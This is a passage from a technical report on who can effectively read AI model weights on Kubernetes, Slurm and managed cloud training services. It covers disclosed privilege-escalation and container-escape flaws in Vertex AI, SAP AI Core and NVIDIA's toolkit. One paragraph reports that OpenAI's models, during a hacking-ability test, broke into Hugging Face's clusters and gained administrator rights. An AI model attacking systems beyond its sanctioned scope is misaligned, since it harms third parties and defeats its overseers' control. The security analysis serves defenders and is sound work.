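An administrator at the company might give permission to create pods to Kubernetes' built-in group for all authenticated users instead of listing 120 names. On Google's managed Kubernetes service, according to Google Cloud, that group includes everyone who has signed in with a Google account, even a personal Gmail account. Anyone with a Google account who could reach the API server would then be an effective reader of the weights.

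### Job controllers

Researchers rarely create pods themselves. They usually create an object that describes a whole job, and a controller, a program that runs continuously in the cluster, creates the pods. Kubernetes has a simple built-in Job object. Add-ons provide others, including TrainJob and RayJob, which the Kubernetes 1.37 announcement mentions (Kubernetes, 2026). TrainJob belongs to Kubeflow, a set of machine-learning tools, and RayJob to Ray, a framework for running Python programs on many machines. Argo Workflows, another add-on, runs multi-step pipelines, usually with one pod per step.

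When the researcher creates a TrainJob, the API server checks whether the researcher may create TrainJobs. The controller then creates the pods using its own service account, so the server checks whether the controller may create pods and never checks whether the researcher may. The controller has this permission because its purpose is to create pods. The pods run the researcher's program under whichever account the job specifies.

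So an audit of the right to create pods can miss nearly everyone with indirect read access to the weights. Suppose the company's 120 researchers may create TrainJobs but not pods. A list of who may create pods in the namespace would contain a few administrators and some controllers, but no researchers. E(o) is still 120 as long as a TrainJob lets its submitter choose the program and the service account.

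Administrators therefore need to check every type of object that leads to a pod, and new types can appear at any time. The Kubernetes project warns that a role with a wildcard for all object types also covers types that don't exist yet. If a researcher has such a role in the namespace and someone installs Ray on the cluster, the researcher can create RayJobs in that namespace without any change to the role.

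Controllers also complicate rules that depend on who sent a request. Suppose an administrator adds a rule that only the 20 cleared researchers may create pods under the weight-reading account. The controller sends the request to create a TrainJob's pods, so the rule blocks even a cleared researcher's TrainJob. If the administrator exempts the controller, the rule lets everyone's TrainJobs through. The Kubernetes project similarly warns that exempting a controller from the Pod Security Standards implicitly exempts every user who can create the objects it handles.

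A controller can also reduce access by limiting what users may choose. If a company's own controller accepts only a dataset and a few training settings, and always runs a program the company has approved, its users cannot run their own code under the account. Like customers of a commercial fine-tuning service, they are not effective readers of the weights.

### Slurm on top of Kubernetes

Some organisations run Slurm on a Kubernetes cluster, for example with SchedMD's Slinky tools, so that researchers can keep their Slurm scripts. The identity a job uses to access storage then depends on how the two systems are combined. In one arrangement, each Slurm compute node is a long-running pod, and Slurm starts jobs inside it under the submitters' Linux user IDs, so the usual file permissions apply to a shared file system. Access to a cloud bucket, however, depends on the pod's service account, which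 any job in the pod may be able to use if it can read the pod's token. In the other arrangement, users create Kubernetes pods and Slurm only decides where and when they run. Those pods have Kubernetes identities, so they don't get the protection of Slurm running each job under its submitter's user ID.

### Is a shared namespace simply a mistake?

Kubernetes developers could reply that the company put its weight-reading account in the wrong namespace. The project recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust, and advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. An optional setting strengthens those boundaries by restricting pods to the secrets listed for their service account, but the project deprecated it in version 1.32 in favor of separate namespaces.

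This reply is right that Kubernetes behaves as its documentation describes and that a separate namespace stops outsiders from using the account. A company that knows the rule can use it to protect a checkpoint.

Research teams have practical reasons to share a namespace, though. Secrets, service accounts and storage claims each belong to a single namespace, so a team that splits into several has to set these up repeatedly and keep them consistent. A job that compares two restricted models needs an account that can read both. If different people have clearance for each model, that account needs a third namespace, open only to people with clearance for both. Researchers also change projects often, and each change means new permissions. For these reasons, a company might put everyone in one research namespace, and the account that reads the weights might end up there too.

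An administrator can also let a service account in one namespace act in another, which is useful for automated pipelines. Suppose a pipeline account in the shared namespace can create pods in the restricted one. Any of the 120 researchers can then reach the weight-reading account through the pipeline account, so E(o) is back to 120, even though only 20 people have permission to create pods in the restricted namespace.

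If the namespace is the boundary, the list of people who can create any kind of workload in it is in practice an access list for the weights. The company should review it as carefully as the bucket's access list. At many companies the two lists probably have different owners, and whoever adds a colleague to a namespace may be thinking about access to GPUs rather than to weights.

### Can Kubernetes limit which service account a user chooses?

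An administrator can use role-based access control to allow or forbid the creation of pods in a namespace, but cannot write a role that lets someone create pods under one service account and not another. This is because the name of the service account is a field inside the pod request.

Kubernetes requires one permission to issue a token for an existing service account and another to impersonate the account (send requests in its name). Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* describes a permission to impersonate a single service account in one namespace, and Láznička and Käldström (2026), in *SIG Auth*, list the feature as a beta in version 1.36. But a researcher with neither permission can still get the account's access by creating a pod that names it.

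Admission control can close this gap, because it examines the contents of a request. Kubernetes has a built-in way to write admission rules, and several add-ons offer ready-made ones. *Restrict Service Account*, a sample policy for the Kyverno add-on, limits the pods in a namespace to a list of approved accounts. Stakater's *Restricting Service Accounts per Tenant* describes a list of accounts that pods may not use. A cluster has no such rule unless an administrator adds it.

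*KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) describes several drawbacks of combining roles with admission rules. Administrators have to grant too much access with a role and then remember to restrict it with an admission rule. They must also make sure the rule is active before the role takes effect, or people will have the excess access in the meantime. The query people use to check their permissions ignores admission rules, so they discover the limit only when the cluster rejects a request.

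His proposal, called conditional authorization, would let a permission depend on the contents of the object. In one of his examples, a user named Alice may create storage volumes only if they are of the type "dev". The API server would decide in two phases. It would first apply the parts of the policy that depend only on the user, the action and the type of object, and reject requests from users with no permission at all. For Alice, it would then check that the volume's type is "dev" once it had read the whole request. A condition on a pod's service account could take the same form.

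This does not seem to be available yet. Láznička and Käldström reported in March 2026 that the project had accepted the proposal and that coding was under way. *Last Week in Kubernetes Development*, a newsletter, later reported the first of a series of code changes, aimed at version 1.37. But the Kubernetes announcement of that version in August 2026 does not mention the feature, and neither does Palark's *Kubernetes 1.37*, a survey of the version's new experimental features written shortly before the release.

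Even with conditional authorization, a condition on pods would directly limit only the people who create pods themselves. To limit researchers who create TrainJobs, an administrator would need a similar condition on TrainJobs, and another on every other type of job object on the cluster.

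## In a managed cloud training service, whose identity does a job run under?

A job in a managed cloud training service can run under an identity that the submitter names, a default identity that the provider supplies, or the submitter's own identity. Cloud providers normally require a separate permission before a submitter can name an identity. On Google's service, a submitter doesn't need that permission to use the default identity, which can read every storage bucket in the customer's project.

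In a managed service, the provider runs the cluster. The customer submits a program, usually packaged as a container, and the provider finds machines, runs the program and releases the machines afterwards. Examples are Amazon SageMaker, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Vertex AI, which Google has renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

The machines that run a training job are often outside the customer's part of the cloud. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources and permissions into projects, and Vertex AI runs training jobs in a separate project that Google manages. A job there needs an identity that the customer's storage recognises, or it cannot load a checkpoint.

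### The three possible identities

On SageMaker, every request for a training job has to name a role, and the program gets that role's permissions. A company can create one role for each model or team. Vertex AI also lets the submitter name an identity, which is a service account that the customer has created.

On Vertex AI, the submitter can leave the service account field blank. According to Google Cloud, the job then runs as the Custom Code Service Agent. A service agent is a service account that Google creates and manages so that its services can work with the customer's data. Each project has one Custom Code Service Agent, so all jobs in a project without a named account share it.

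Azure Machine Learning can let a job read storage under the submitter's own identity. As on Slurm, people then can't use a job to read weights they couldn't already read, but everyone who fine-tunes a checkpoint needs direct access to it. An automated nightly pipeline has no person whose identity it could use, so companies generally need service identities for some jobs.

### The permission to hand over an identity

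If anyone could choose any identity for a training job, a researcher who can't read a checkpoint could run a job under a role that can. Cloud providers prevent this by requiring a delegation permission. Kubernetes role-based access control has no equivalent.

AWS calls its delegation permission PassRole. When a researcher requests a SageMaker job, AWS checks whether the researcher may create training jobs and may pass the named role to SageMaker. An administrator can limit PassRole to particular roles and particular AWS services. The role also has its own rule about which services may use it. Passing a role isn't a separate operation and doesn't produce its own log entry, so an investigator has to look for the role in the job's entry.

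Google calls the permission actAs and includes it in its ready-made Service Account User role. Two posts on Google's user forum describe requests that Google refused because the user lacked this permission. In *PipelineJob using a dedicated service account*, a project owner had named an account for a job, and the job ran when the owner left the account out and let Google use the default. In *Service account error in Vertex AI pipeline while uploading the fine-tuned model*, KK solved the problem by adding the Service Account User role.

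Two forum posts are weak evidence, and Google's error message also appears when the account doesn't exist. But the posts suggest how access within a company can gradually broaden when people are in a hurry. A researcher can avoid the check by using the default identity, or an administrator can grant the researcher the Service Account User role for the whole project, which lets them act as every service account in it, including any that can read weights.

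On Azure, administrators can attach an identity to a group of machines, and jobs on those machines can then use it. Azure checks for permission to assign the identity when the administrator attaches it, not when someone submits a job. Anyone who can submit jobs to those machines can therefore use the identity, even without permission to assign it.

Similarly, Google says that a user who creates a Ray cluster under a customer's own service account needs the actAs permission on that account. This check also happens before anyone else uses the cluster.

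### What Google's default identity can read

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the Custom Code Service Agent can list, read, write and delete objects in the project's storage buckets, and it can read tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Under this identity, a job that sorts customer emails has the same access to a checkpoint in the project as a job that fine-tunes the company's best model.

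Google warns in the same document that the permission to create custom jobs is "highly privileged" and "effectively grants editor-level access" to other services in the project, such as Cloud Storage. The warning is in the description of the service agent's role, which customers are not supposed to give to people, so an administrator deciding whether to let a researcher create jobs has little reason to read it. The service's ready-made Editor role, which an administrator might well give to a researcher, includes the permission to create custom jobs.

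Google Cloud uses the default identity for custom jobs, custom training pipelines, and hyperparameter tuning jobs, which train several versions of a model to find the best settings. An auditor who lists only the people who may create custom jobs could miss others with the same access to storage.

The identity can also start custom jobs. This adds no access if the new jobs run under the same default identity. But if an administrator gives the service agent more rights, all jobs in the project get them, including the new ones.

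The default access is limited to the project. To let Vertex AI read a bucket in another project, an administrator has to give the service agent a role there. A company can therefore keep a checkpoint away from default jobs by storing it in a separate project, as long as nobody gives the service agent access to it.

### The 2024 custom-job finding

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this arrangement and described two vulnerabilities in *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024. The first began with a user who had permission to create custom jobs.

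The researchers created a job with their own program in its container, which let them look around inside the container while the job ran. The program was running as the Custom Code Service Agent, and they obtained the agent's credentials from the metadata service. With those credentials they could list all the service accounts in the project, access every BigQuery table, create storage buckets, and read, write and delete any bucket. Unit 42 stressed that the permission to create custom jobs was enough to gain this access.

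The access went slightly beyond the customer's own data. A startup script on the machine contained details of Google's internal software repositories, and the researchers downloaded container images from them that their original account could not open. They couldn't determine how far this exposure went.

Vertex AI gave the customer's code an identity with far more access than the job needed, and did not compare what the submitter could read with what the job could read. Everyone who may create a custom job therefore belongs in E(o) for every checkpoint in the project.

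### A deployed model that could read other models

Unit 42's second finding concerned deployment, which makes a trained model available to answer requests. On Vertex AI, a deployed model also runs in a container under a workload identity, in a project that Google manages. Permission to deploy a model can therefore include permission to run code, though it sounds less powerful than permission to submit a job.

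The researchers deployed a model in their test environment, using a container that included their own program. The program ran under a prediction account with read-only access and could list the Kubernetes clusters in the Google-managed project. The account was linked to identities inside those clusters through workload identity federation, so the program could also see what was running there.

The researchers found the container images of other deployed models, including those that other teams had deployed from the same customer project, and were able to download them. They also found storage buckets with the files of all the deployed models, and the account could copy those files.

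Some of those files were adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that fine-tuning produces for a large language model while leaving the original weights unchanged. Google's web console had disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models, but the researchers could still copy the adapter files because the prediction account had permission to read the bucket.

The researchers obtained the ordinary machine-learning models themselves. For the language models, they obtained the adapters but did not report obtaining Google's base model, which a thief would also need to run the fine-tuned version. An adapter is still worth protecting because it contains what the company added by training on its own data.

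The account could read the files of every deployment, though it needed only those of one. Anyone who could deploy a model in the project could therefore, in effect, read every other deployed model. An outsider could get the same access if an employee deployed the outsider's malicious model by mistake. Unit 42 recommended that companies let very few people deploy models in a project with sensitive models, and that they keep test projects separate from production.

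### What the 2024 fixes changed

Unit 42 and SC Media both said that Google had implemented fixes for the two issues. Neither explained how the fixes worked, so it is hard to tell from their accounts what a customer can now rely on.

For deployed models, Google's current documentation is consistent with narrower access. Google Cloud says the default prediction account can read the files of the model it serves and tells customers not to rely on it for any other permissions, though the account may still have others.

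The broad default for custom jobs remained after Google's 2024 fixes. In July 2026, Google's list of permissions still gave the Custom Code Service Agent read and write access to the project's storage and included a warning about editor-level access. A company should therefore assume that people who can create custom jobs in a project can read the checkpoints in its buckets.

### Read-only users on Ray clusters

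In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber reported in *Double Agent* a way to reach the same service agent without permission to create jobs. They examined Ray on Vertex AI, a feature that keeps a Ray cluster running for a team to use. By default, Google attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others.

The researchers used an account with two permissions, one to list such clusters and one to view their details. Google's ready-made Viewer role for Vertex AI includes both. When they opened a cluster's page in the web console with this account, they found a link to an interactive shell on the head node. The shell ran as root, so a viewer could run any program on the machine and get the service agent's credentials from the metadata service.

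The service agent has permission to issue access tokens for other service accounts, which could have exposed whatever those accounts can read. But Shparaga and Hasson found that the credentials on the head node had a restricted scope, which limits the Google services that accept them, and that this blocked such operations. They could still use the credentials to read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data.

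This result is more surprising than the one from 2024 because the Viewer role is meant for looking at settings. People who create custom jobs already have permission to run code, so only the breadth of the job's identity is unexpected in their case. Companies tend to give read-only roles freely to managers, auditors and monitoring tools because they seem harmless. If the project has a Ray cluster under the default identity and a bucket with checkpoints, all of those people and tools can effectively read the weights.

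### Default access for deployed agents

Shparaga and Hasson also examined Agent Engine, a part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model decides which tools to call, and each tool is ordinary code. Someone with permission to update an agent could replace a tool's code. When a user's question caused the agent to call that tool, the new code ran under another Google-managed identity, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

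That identity could read the agent's chat sessions, its stored memories, and the project's storage buckets. The person making the update needed no storage permissions of their own, because the update process could collect the new code from any Google Cloud customer's public bucket.

Shparaga and Hasson call both of their findings confused deputy attacks. The label fits the agent case reasonably well, because the agent has a legitimate purpose and uses its authority for someone who lacks it. It fits the Ray case less well, because the viewer simply gets a shell on the machine.

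Unit 42 reached the same service agent by deploying an agent of its own. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, reports that the agent's default identity gave unrestricted read access to all storage buckets in the customer's project. The identity could also download restricted container images belonging to Google. Its credentials had very wide scopes that extended in principle to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but this was only a potential weakness, because Google does not give the identity the further permissions it would need to open those services.

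Deploying an agent raises the same question about weights as submitting a training job. If a product team builds a customer-support agent in the project where the company keeps its checkpoints, the people who can change the agent's code can read the checkpoints, even though the agent has nothing to do with training.

### Google's replies

Google fixed the two issues from 2024, but in 2026 it told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. Shparaga and Hasson noted that the configuration was still the default when they published, and that customers had no guarantee of a patch.

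In response to Unit 42's agent study, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can access. It also changed its agent deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Google confirmed that controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images it can download. Its main advice was to "Bring Your Own Service Account", which means replacing the default account with one that has only the permissions the agent needs.

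The case for Google's position is strongest for custom jobs, which exist to run the customer's code. A broad default lets a new customer start training without first designing a set of identities. Google documents the access and offers an alternative. It also treats the project as the natural boundary, much as the Kubernetes developers treat the namespace, so a customer whose data varies in sensitivity can use several projects.

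The argument is weaker for Ray, because administrators cannot learn from documentation of the service agent's permissions that a read-only role comes with a root shell under that identity. Administrators rely on the names of ready-made roles, and "Viewer" suggests read-only access, not the root shell XM Cyber found. XM Cyber advised companies to review who has the Viewer role and to restrict the two cluster permissions to people who need access to the machines.

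Another problem with relying on the customer is that the safe configuration takes extra work. A company has to create an account, choose its permissions, and let each submitter act as that account. If the company does nothing, its jobs still work under the unsafe configuration, and it may never notice how much they can read.

### Counting effective readers under default and named identities

Suppose the invented company moves its training to Vertex AI. Its checkpoint is in a bucket in the main project, and the same 8 people are on the access list. In that project, 120 people, including those 8, may create custom jobs. If the jobs run under the default identity, E(o) is 120. If the project also has a Ray cluster under the default identity and 50 other people have the Viewer role, E(o) rises to 170.

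To use a named identity, the company creates a service account for jobs that need the checkpoint, lets that account read the bucket, and gives 20 people, including the 8, the right to act as it. E(o) does not change, because the other 100 submitters can't name the new account but can leave the service account field blank. Their jobs then run as the service agent, which can still read the bucket.

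The company therefore also has to remove the default identity's access to the checkpoint. It can move the bucket to a separate project where the service agent has no role and the 120 submitters have no rights. Then only jobs under the named account can read the checkpoint, and E(o) falls to 20, plus any administrators who can change these permissions. If somebody later grants all 120 submitters the Service Account User role on the whole main project, and the named account is in that project, E(o) returns to 120.

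The company also needs to be careful with Ray. If it creates a Ray cluster under the named account, the head node has that account's credentials. Shparaga and Hasson reported their test with the default identity, but if the Viewer's shell works the same way on this cluster, the 50 viewers can once again read the checkpoint and E(o) is 70.

Google Cloud suggests named accounts for projects where many users launch jobs and each user's jobs may read only certain data, but it allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service. The company therefore cannot give each of its 120 researchers a separate account in one project. It would have to group them by team or by model, and everyone in a group would have the same access.

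Batch inference, which runs a model over a large stored dataset, still uses Google's service agent to read and write storage even if the customer has configured its own account. To run batch inference on data in the restricted project, the company has to give the service agent access there. It should then keep that data in a different bucket from the checkpoint and limit the agent's role to the data bucket.

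If a service account is in a different project from the jobs, Google requires the customer to let Vertex AI's main service agent create tokens for the account. Custom jobs use a different service agent by default, so the 120 submitters do not automatically get the account's access. But anyone who found a way to run code as the main service agent could read the checkpoint, so an auditor who traces E(o) has to include that agent.

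If the jobs could run under each submitter's own identity, as Azure allows, E(o) would be 8. It would rise to 20 once the other 12 people who need to fine-tune the model joined the access list.

On SageMaker the company would have no default identity, because each request has to name a role. But this may not reduce the number of effective readers. Many teams begin with one role that can read all of their buckets, and give everyone permission to pass it. All 120 submitters would then be effective readers, as they were under Google's service agent.

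## Can a job reach weights that its own identity may not read?

A job can reach weights that its own identity may not read if its code breaks through the isolation between itself and the rest of the cluster. The job can then take control of something that can read the checkpoint, such as the machine it runs on or a service that manages the cluster. A company can lose its weights this way even if it avoids the mistake in the earlier cases, which was letting too many people use an identity with permission to read them.

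This matters most on clusters that run code for people who should not see each other's data. Cloud AI services are built this way because their business is running customers' programs.

### An ordinary customer on SAP AI Core

The cloud security company Wiz tested the isolation of SAP AI Core, the software company SAP's service for developing, training and running AI models. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes how the researchers started as a customer with basic permissions and gained administrator rights over the cluster.

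They could run their own code without exploiting a flaw, because the service let customers submit an Argo workflow and started a pod from it. But SAP had planned for hostile code. A proxy in a second container of each pod controlled the pod's network traffic and kept it away from SAP's internal network. Admission control rejected pod requests with dangerous settings, such as running as root.

Wiz counted five flaws, and a different check was missing each time.

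1. Admission control overlooked two settings. One let the containers in a pod see each other's running programs, which exposed the proxy's own access token. The other let the customer pick almost any user number for the pod, including one that the platform had reserved for itself and exempted from the network limits. The missing check was a rule that customer code may not share processes or a user number with the platform's own components.
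2. A logging service on the internal network sent its full configuration to any caller, including AWS keys. The keys opened a storage bucket with logs from SAP's services and from customers' pods. The service did not check who was calling, and it did not strip the keys from its reply.
3. Six file shares held code and training datasets, sorted by customer number. They asked for no credentials, so anyone who could reach them over the network could read and change the files. SC Media noted that this was the file service's default configuration.
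4. A server belonging to an old version of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, answered queries from anyone. Its answers contained keys to SAP's internal stores of container images and software packages. The missing check was authentication of the people and programs that sent queries.
5. The same server also accepted installation requests. The researchers asked it to install a pod with administrator rights, and it did so. It never checked whether the caller had the right to install anything.

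The Helm server is a clearer example of a confused deputy than a shared training account. The researchers did not have permission to create an administrator pod, but the server did, and it used its own permissions to create one for them.

With administrator rights, an attacker could have entered other customers' pods and taken their models, datasets and code. The researchers could also read the secrets that customers had stored in the service. Wiz's test account, for example, held keys to its AWS storage, an SAP database service and a store of container images. So even a checkpoint in a customer's own AWS bucket, with a correct access list, might have depended on SAP's isolation. In effect, every customer who could submit a workflow could read every checkpoint that the service held or had keys to. Wiz said its research compromised no customer data.

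Only the admission control flaw concerns the barrier around the job itself. The other four involve services that trusted any caller on the internal network. Wiz argued that stronger checks in those services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident, and the order of events supports this. Getting past the network limits showed the researchers how the cluster was configured, but they reached customer data only through the unprotected services.

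Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP replied two days later. On 16 February SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the keys it had exposed. On 28 February Wiz bypassed that fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May, a date SecurityWeek also gives, and Wiz published on 17 July. The complete fix took 111 days from the first report, and the failed first attempt accounts for much of that time. Wiz does not describe how the final fixes work.

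### Similar findings at other services

Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code* describes a comparable problem at Google, found in a later study by Unit 42. Code in a container that served a model could obtain a broad token belonging to Google's own infrastructure, and the researchers used it to read the model files of other deployments. As in Unit 42's 2024 work on Vertex AI, covered in the previous section, code that the platform did not write could obtain a powerful credential. Google fixed the issue.

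The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, shows that a processing job can lead to cluster credentials in a real attack. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), OpenAI's models carried out the attack from 9 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the attacker ran code on a worker that processes datasets, then gained machine-level control, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. The security company HiddenLayer adds that the attacker became administrator on more than one of them. The attacker opened only five customer datasets and no customer models, according to the later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).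 Hugging Face closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its admission controls.

Services that require no credentials are also still common. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava scanned the internet between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers with a GPU monitoring service open to anyone without authentication. The service reveals a machine's hardware and how busy it is, but not model weights. Still, nearly 300 organisations left it open to the internet, and they are unlikely to guard the services on their internal networks more carefully.

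### Why GPU jobs strain container isolation

Only the operating system separates the containers on a machine. It gives each one its own view of files, processes and network, but they all share its kernel, or core. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so code inside it has fewer ways to affect the rest of the machine.

A training program in a container needs the GPU, but the driver that controls the GPU belongs to the host (the machine outside the container). Each time a GPU container starts, a program on the host therefore has to connect it to the driver and the device. On many clusters, that program is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Part of the toolkit runs as root on the host while the container is being prepared, and it has to work with a container image that the submitter may have built. If the toolkit handles anything in that image unsafely, the submitter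 can influence a program that has full control of the machine.

Wiz found that AI providers tend to run different customers' models and training jobs in containers that share a GPU. This led its researchers to start looking at NVIDIA's software.

### Three years of flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

In 2024, Wiz reported a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, that affected every version of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.16.1. The toolkit checked something in the container and used it a moment later, without checking that it had not changed. According to Wiz (2024), a malicious container could escape and take full control of the host, including the data of other containers there. The security company Trend Micro rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10.

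NVIDIA learned of the flaw on 1 September 2024 and released a fix that month, but Trend Micro found in October that the fix was incomplete. According to iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, Wiz and NVIDIA then worked together to complete it. AWS released new machine images for its Kubernetes service, but cluster operators had to switch to them because clusters that kept the old images remained vulnerable.

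Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the next vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, which also scored 9.0. A privileged helper on the host took some of its settings from the container image, and those settings could make it run the submitter's code as root. The toolkit should have kept the container's settings from reaching programs on the host. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and 1.17.8 fixed it. Wiz reported it at a hacking competition on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July.

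Wiz warned that internet exposure, which security teams usually use to decide which machines to patch first, was irrelevant here because the attacker only needs to get an image onto the machine. Researchers who bring their own images to a training cluster do that every day.

The most recent flaw, CVE-2026-24260, scored 8.5 and is another gap between a check and the use of what was checked. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates it to 1 July in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says that it could let an attacker run code, gain privileges and alter data in toolkit versions through 1.19.0, and that 1.19.1 contains the fix. The description does not mention an escape to the host, but the score assumes an attacker with low privileges, high difficulty, and effects beyond the toolkit, as one would expect of an escape that is hard to carry out. OffSeq, which tracks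 vulnerabilities, lists no reports of exploitation.

After an escape, someone with root on the host can read the memory of the other jobs there, including the decrypted weights of any model in training. They can also read any checkpoints that jobs have copied to the local disk.

The other jobs' credentials may be more useful, since they also work on storage elsewhere. On Kubernetes, the other pods' tokens are on the machine, and its kubelet can fetch their secrets. On Slurm, root can pose as a direct reader to many file servers, as described earlier. If the machine has a cloud role, root can use that too, even where the platform blocks jobs from reaching the metadata service.

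Such access is hard to spot afterwards. Microsoft points out that when an attacker in a compromised pod uses the pod's cloud credentials, the monitoring data show a routine request. If the stolen token belongs to a job that reads the checkpoint every day, the storage log shows a read by an account that normally reads it.

### One flaw at three cloud providers

Wiz used the 2024 flaw against more than ten cloud providers, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes three of them. In each case, the researchers started as normal customers and escaped from their container. On Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, they could not reach any other customer. On Replicate, a service for running models, they saw a limited amount of data, and the company's defenders noticed them. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they gained access to every customer's models, secrets and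 source code.

Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) attribute the difference to how the providers had built their services. Three cases are a small sample, but the comparison is good because the flaw and the starting point were the same in all three. The comparison also fits the SAP study, where the damage depended on what lay behind the first barrier.

Wiz advises assuming that a container can fail and putting a stronger barrier around it, such as a virtual machine. This has become easier for GPU jobs. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has added GPU support to Kata Containers, which are small virtual machines that behave like containers.

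Virtual machines fail too, if less often. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) covers a flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in the hosting company Vercel's live systems. Researchers ran code on the host only in the laboratory. Running code on the host would be more serious for most targets, but someone who wants another job's weights may only need to read memory.

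The GPU is another weak point. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports a Rowhammer attack that defeated the card's error correction and gained root on the host. The A6000 is a workstation card, and NVIDIA's large training GPUs use a different type of memory, so the result may not carry over to them.

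### What shared machines add to the effective readers

Suppose the invented company has done what the section on Kubernetes recommended. The weight-reading account is in a restricted namespace where 20 people may create pods, so E(o) is 20. The other 100 researchers work in another namespace, but the scheduler places pods from both on the same machines to keep the GPUs busy.

If those machines have an unpatched escape flaw, another group of people can reach the checkpoint o:

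S(o) = { u : u can run code on a machine that holds o or the credentials of an identity that can read o }

E(o) contains people whose access works as designed, and S(o) contains people whose access depends on a flaw. If all 100 researchers run jobs on the same machines as the restricted jobs, E(o) and S(o) together contain 120 people, as many as before the company created the restricted namespace.

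A researcher doesn't have to try very hard to get a job placed on the same machine as a restricted one. Suppose the cluster has 500 machines, 40 of which are running restricted jobs at any time, and the scheduler places each ordinary job on one machine at random. Each job then has an 8% chance of sharing a machine with a restricted job. If the researcher submits 30 jobs in a month, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%.

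Real schedulers don't place jobs at random, and a large training job usually fills its machines. This reduces the overlap between jobs but doesn't remove it, because jobs also use the same machines one after another. Someone who gains root on a machine may be able to leave behind a program that is still running when a restricted job arrives, unless the company wipes the machine between jobs.

Each of the 100 people in S(o) needs a working escape and has to attack the company's systems deliberately, whereas the 112 extra readers in the earlier examples only had to name a file. Most employees could not carry out such an attack and would not want to. For a company worried mainly about careless or curious staff, E(o) is the more useful number.

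The need for skill now offers less protection, though. At Hugging Face, AI agents that started from a dataset worker obtained the credentials of several clusters within five days. A company that lets such agents submit jobs should count them in S(o) too.

Patching empties S(o) only until somebody finds the next flaw. The flaws reported in 2024 and 2025 were present in all or nearly all earlier versions of the toolkit, so the 100 researchers had been in S(o) long before anyone reported a problem. If the company instead runs the restricted jobs on separate machines where those researchers cannot run anything, an escape from an ordinary job no longer reaches a machine that holds the weights. The attacker would then have to cross the network, as security researchers did at SAP.

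## Who can put code into a job without being allowed to submit one?

Anyone who can change something that a job loads can put code into that job. The submitter usually writes only a small part of a training job's code. The rest comes from the team's training library, the container image and packages from the internet, and all of it runs under the job's workload identity.

If the job can read the weights, the people behind this code can effectively read them too, but a company that builds its list of readers from the scheduler's permissions will miss them. Unlike submitters, they have to wait until somebody with access starts a job, and they have to plant code that works inside another person's program.

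### Shared training code

Research teams usually keep their training library in a shared repository. When a developer proposes a change and someone merges it into the version that everybody uses, the next job that loads that version runs the new code.

Suppose the invented company has moved its weight-reading account into a restricted namespace where 20 people may create pods. Their jobs all load the same training library, and 60 people, including those 20, can merge changes to it. Any of the other 40 could add code that reads the checkpoint, and that code would run under the weight-reading account as soon as one of the 20 started a job, so E(o) is 60.

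Slurm runs each job under its submitter's user ID, which stops people without read permission from reading the checkpoint with their own jobs but not from adding code to someone else's. If the 8 direct readers all load a library that 60 people, including them, can merge changes to, E(o) rises from 8 to 60. The file server would log a direct reader opening the checkpoint, as it normally does.

Some teams keep scripts in a shared folder instead of a repository. Everyone who can write to the folder can change what other people's jobs do, often without leaving a record. They can even do this after submission. Slurm copies the batch script when the user submits it, but the job loads the programs that the script calls only when it runs, which may be days later.

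### Container images and job templates

A job request names a container image, which the node downloads from a registry, a store of images. The name often includes a tag, a label such as "stable" that the publisher can move to a newer image. The publisher can therefore change the program a job runs while the request stays the same.

Many researchers build their images on a platform team's base image, which contains the operating system files and common machine-learning packages. A change to the base image reaches every image later built on it. If 6 engineers outside the group of 60 can publish the company's base image, E(o) rises to 66. The code they add runs under the job's identity, and a malicious image could also attack the machine it runs on through flaws like those in NVIDIA's container software.

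A job template is a request with most of the fields already filled in. A researcher might choose only a dataset and a learning rate, while the template supplies the image, the command and often the service account. Whoever edits the template therefore chooses the code and sometimes the identity the job runs under. Argo Workflows can store templates as objects in the cluster, and permission to edit them is separate from permission to start a workflow. If 5 more people can edit the template that the 20 researchers use, E(o) is 71, even though none of those 5 is allowed to start a job in the restricted namespace.

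### Build pipelines

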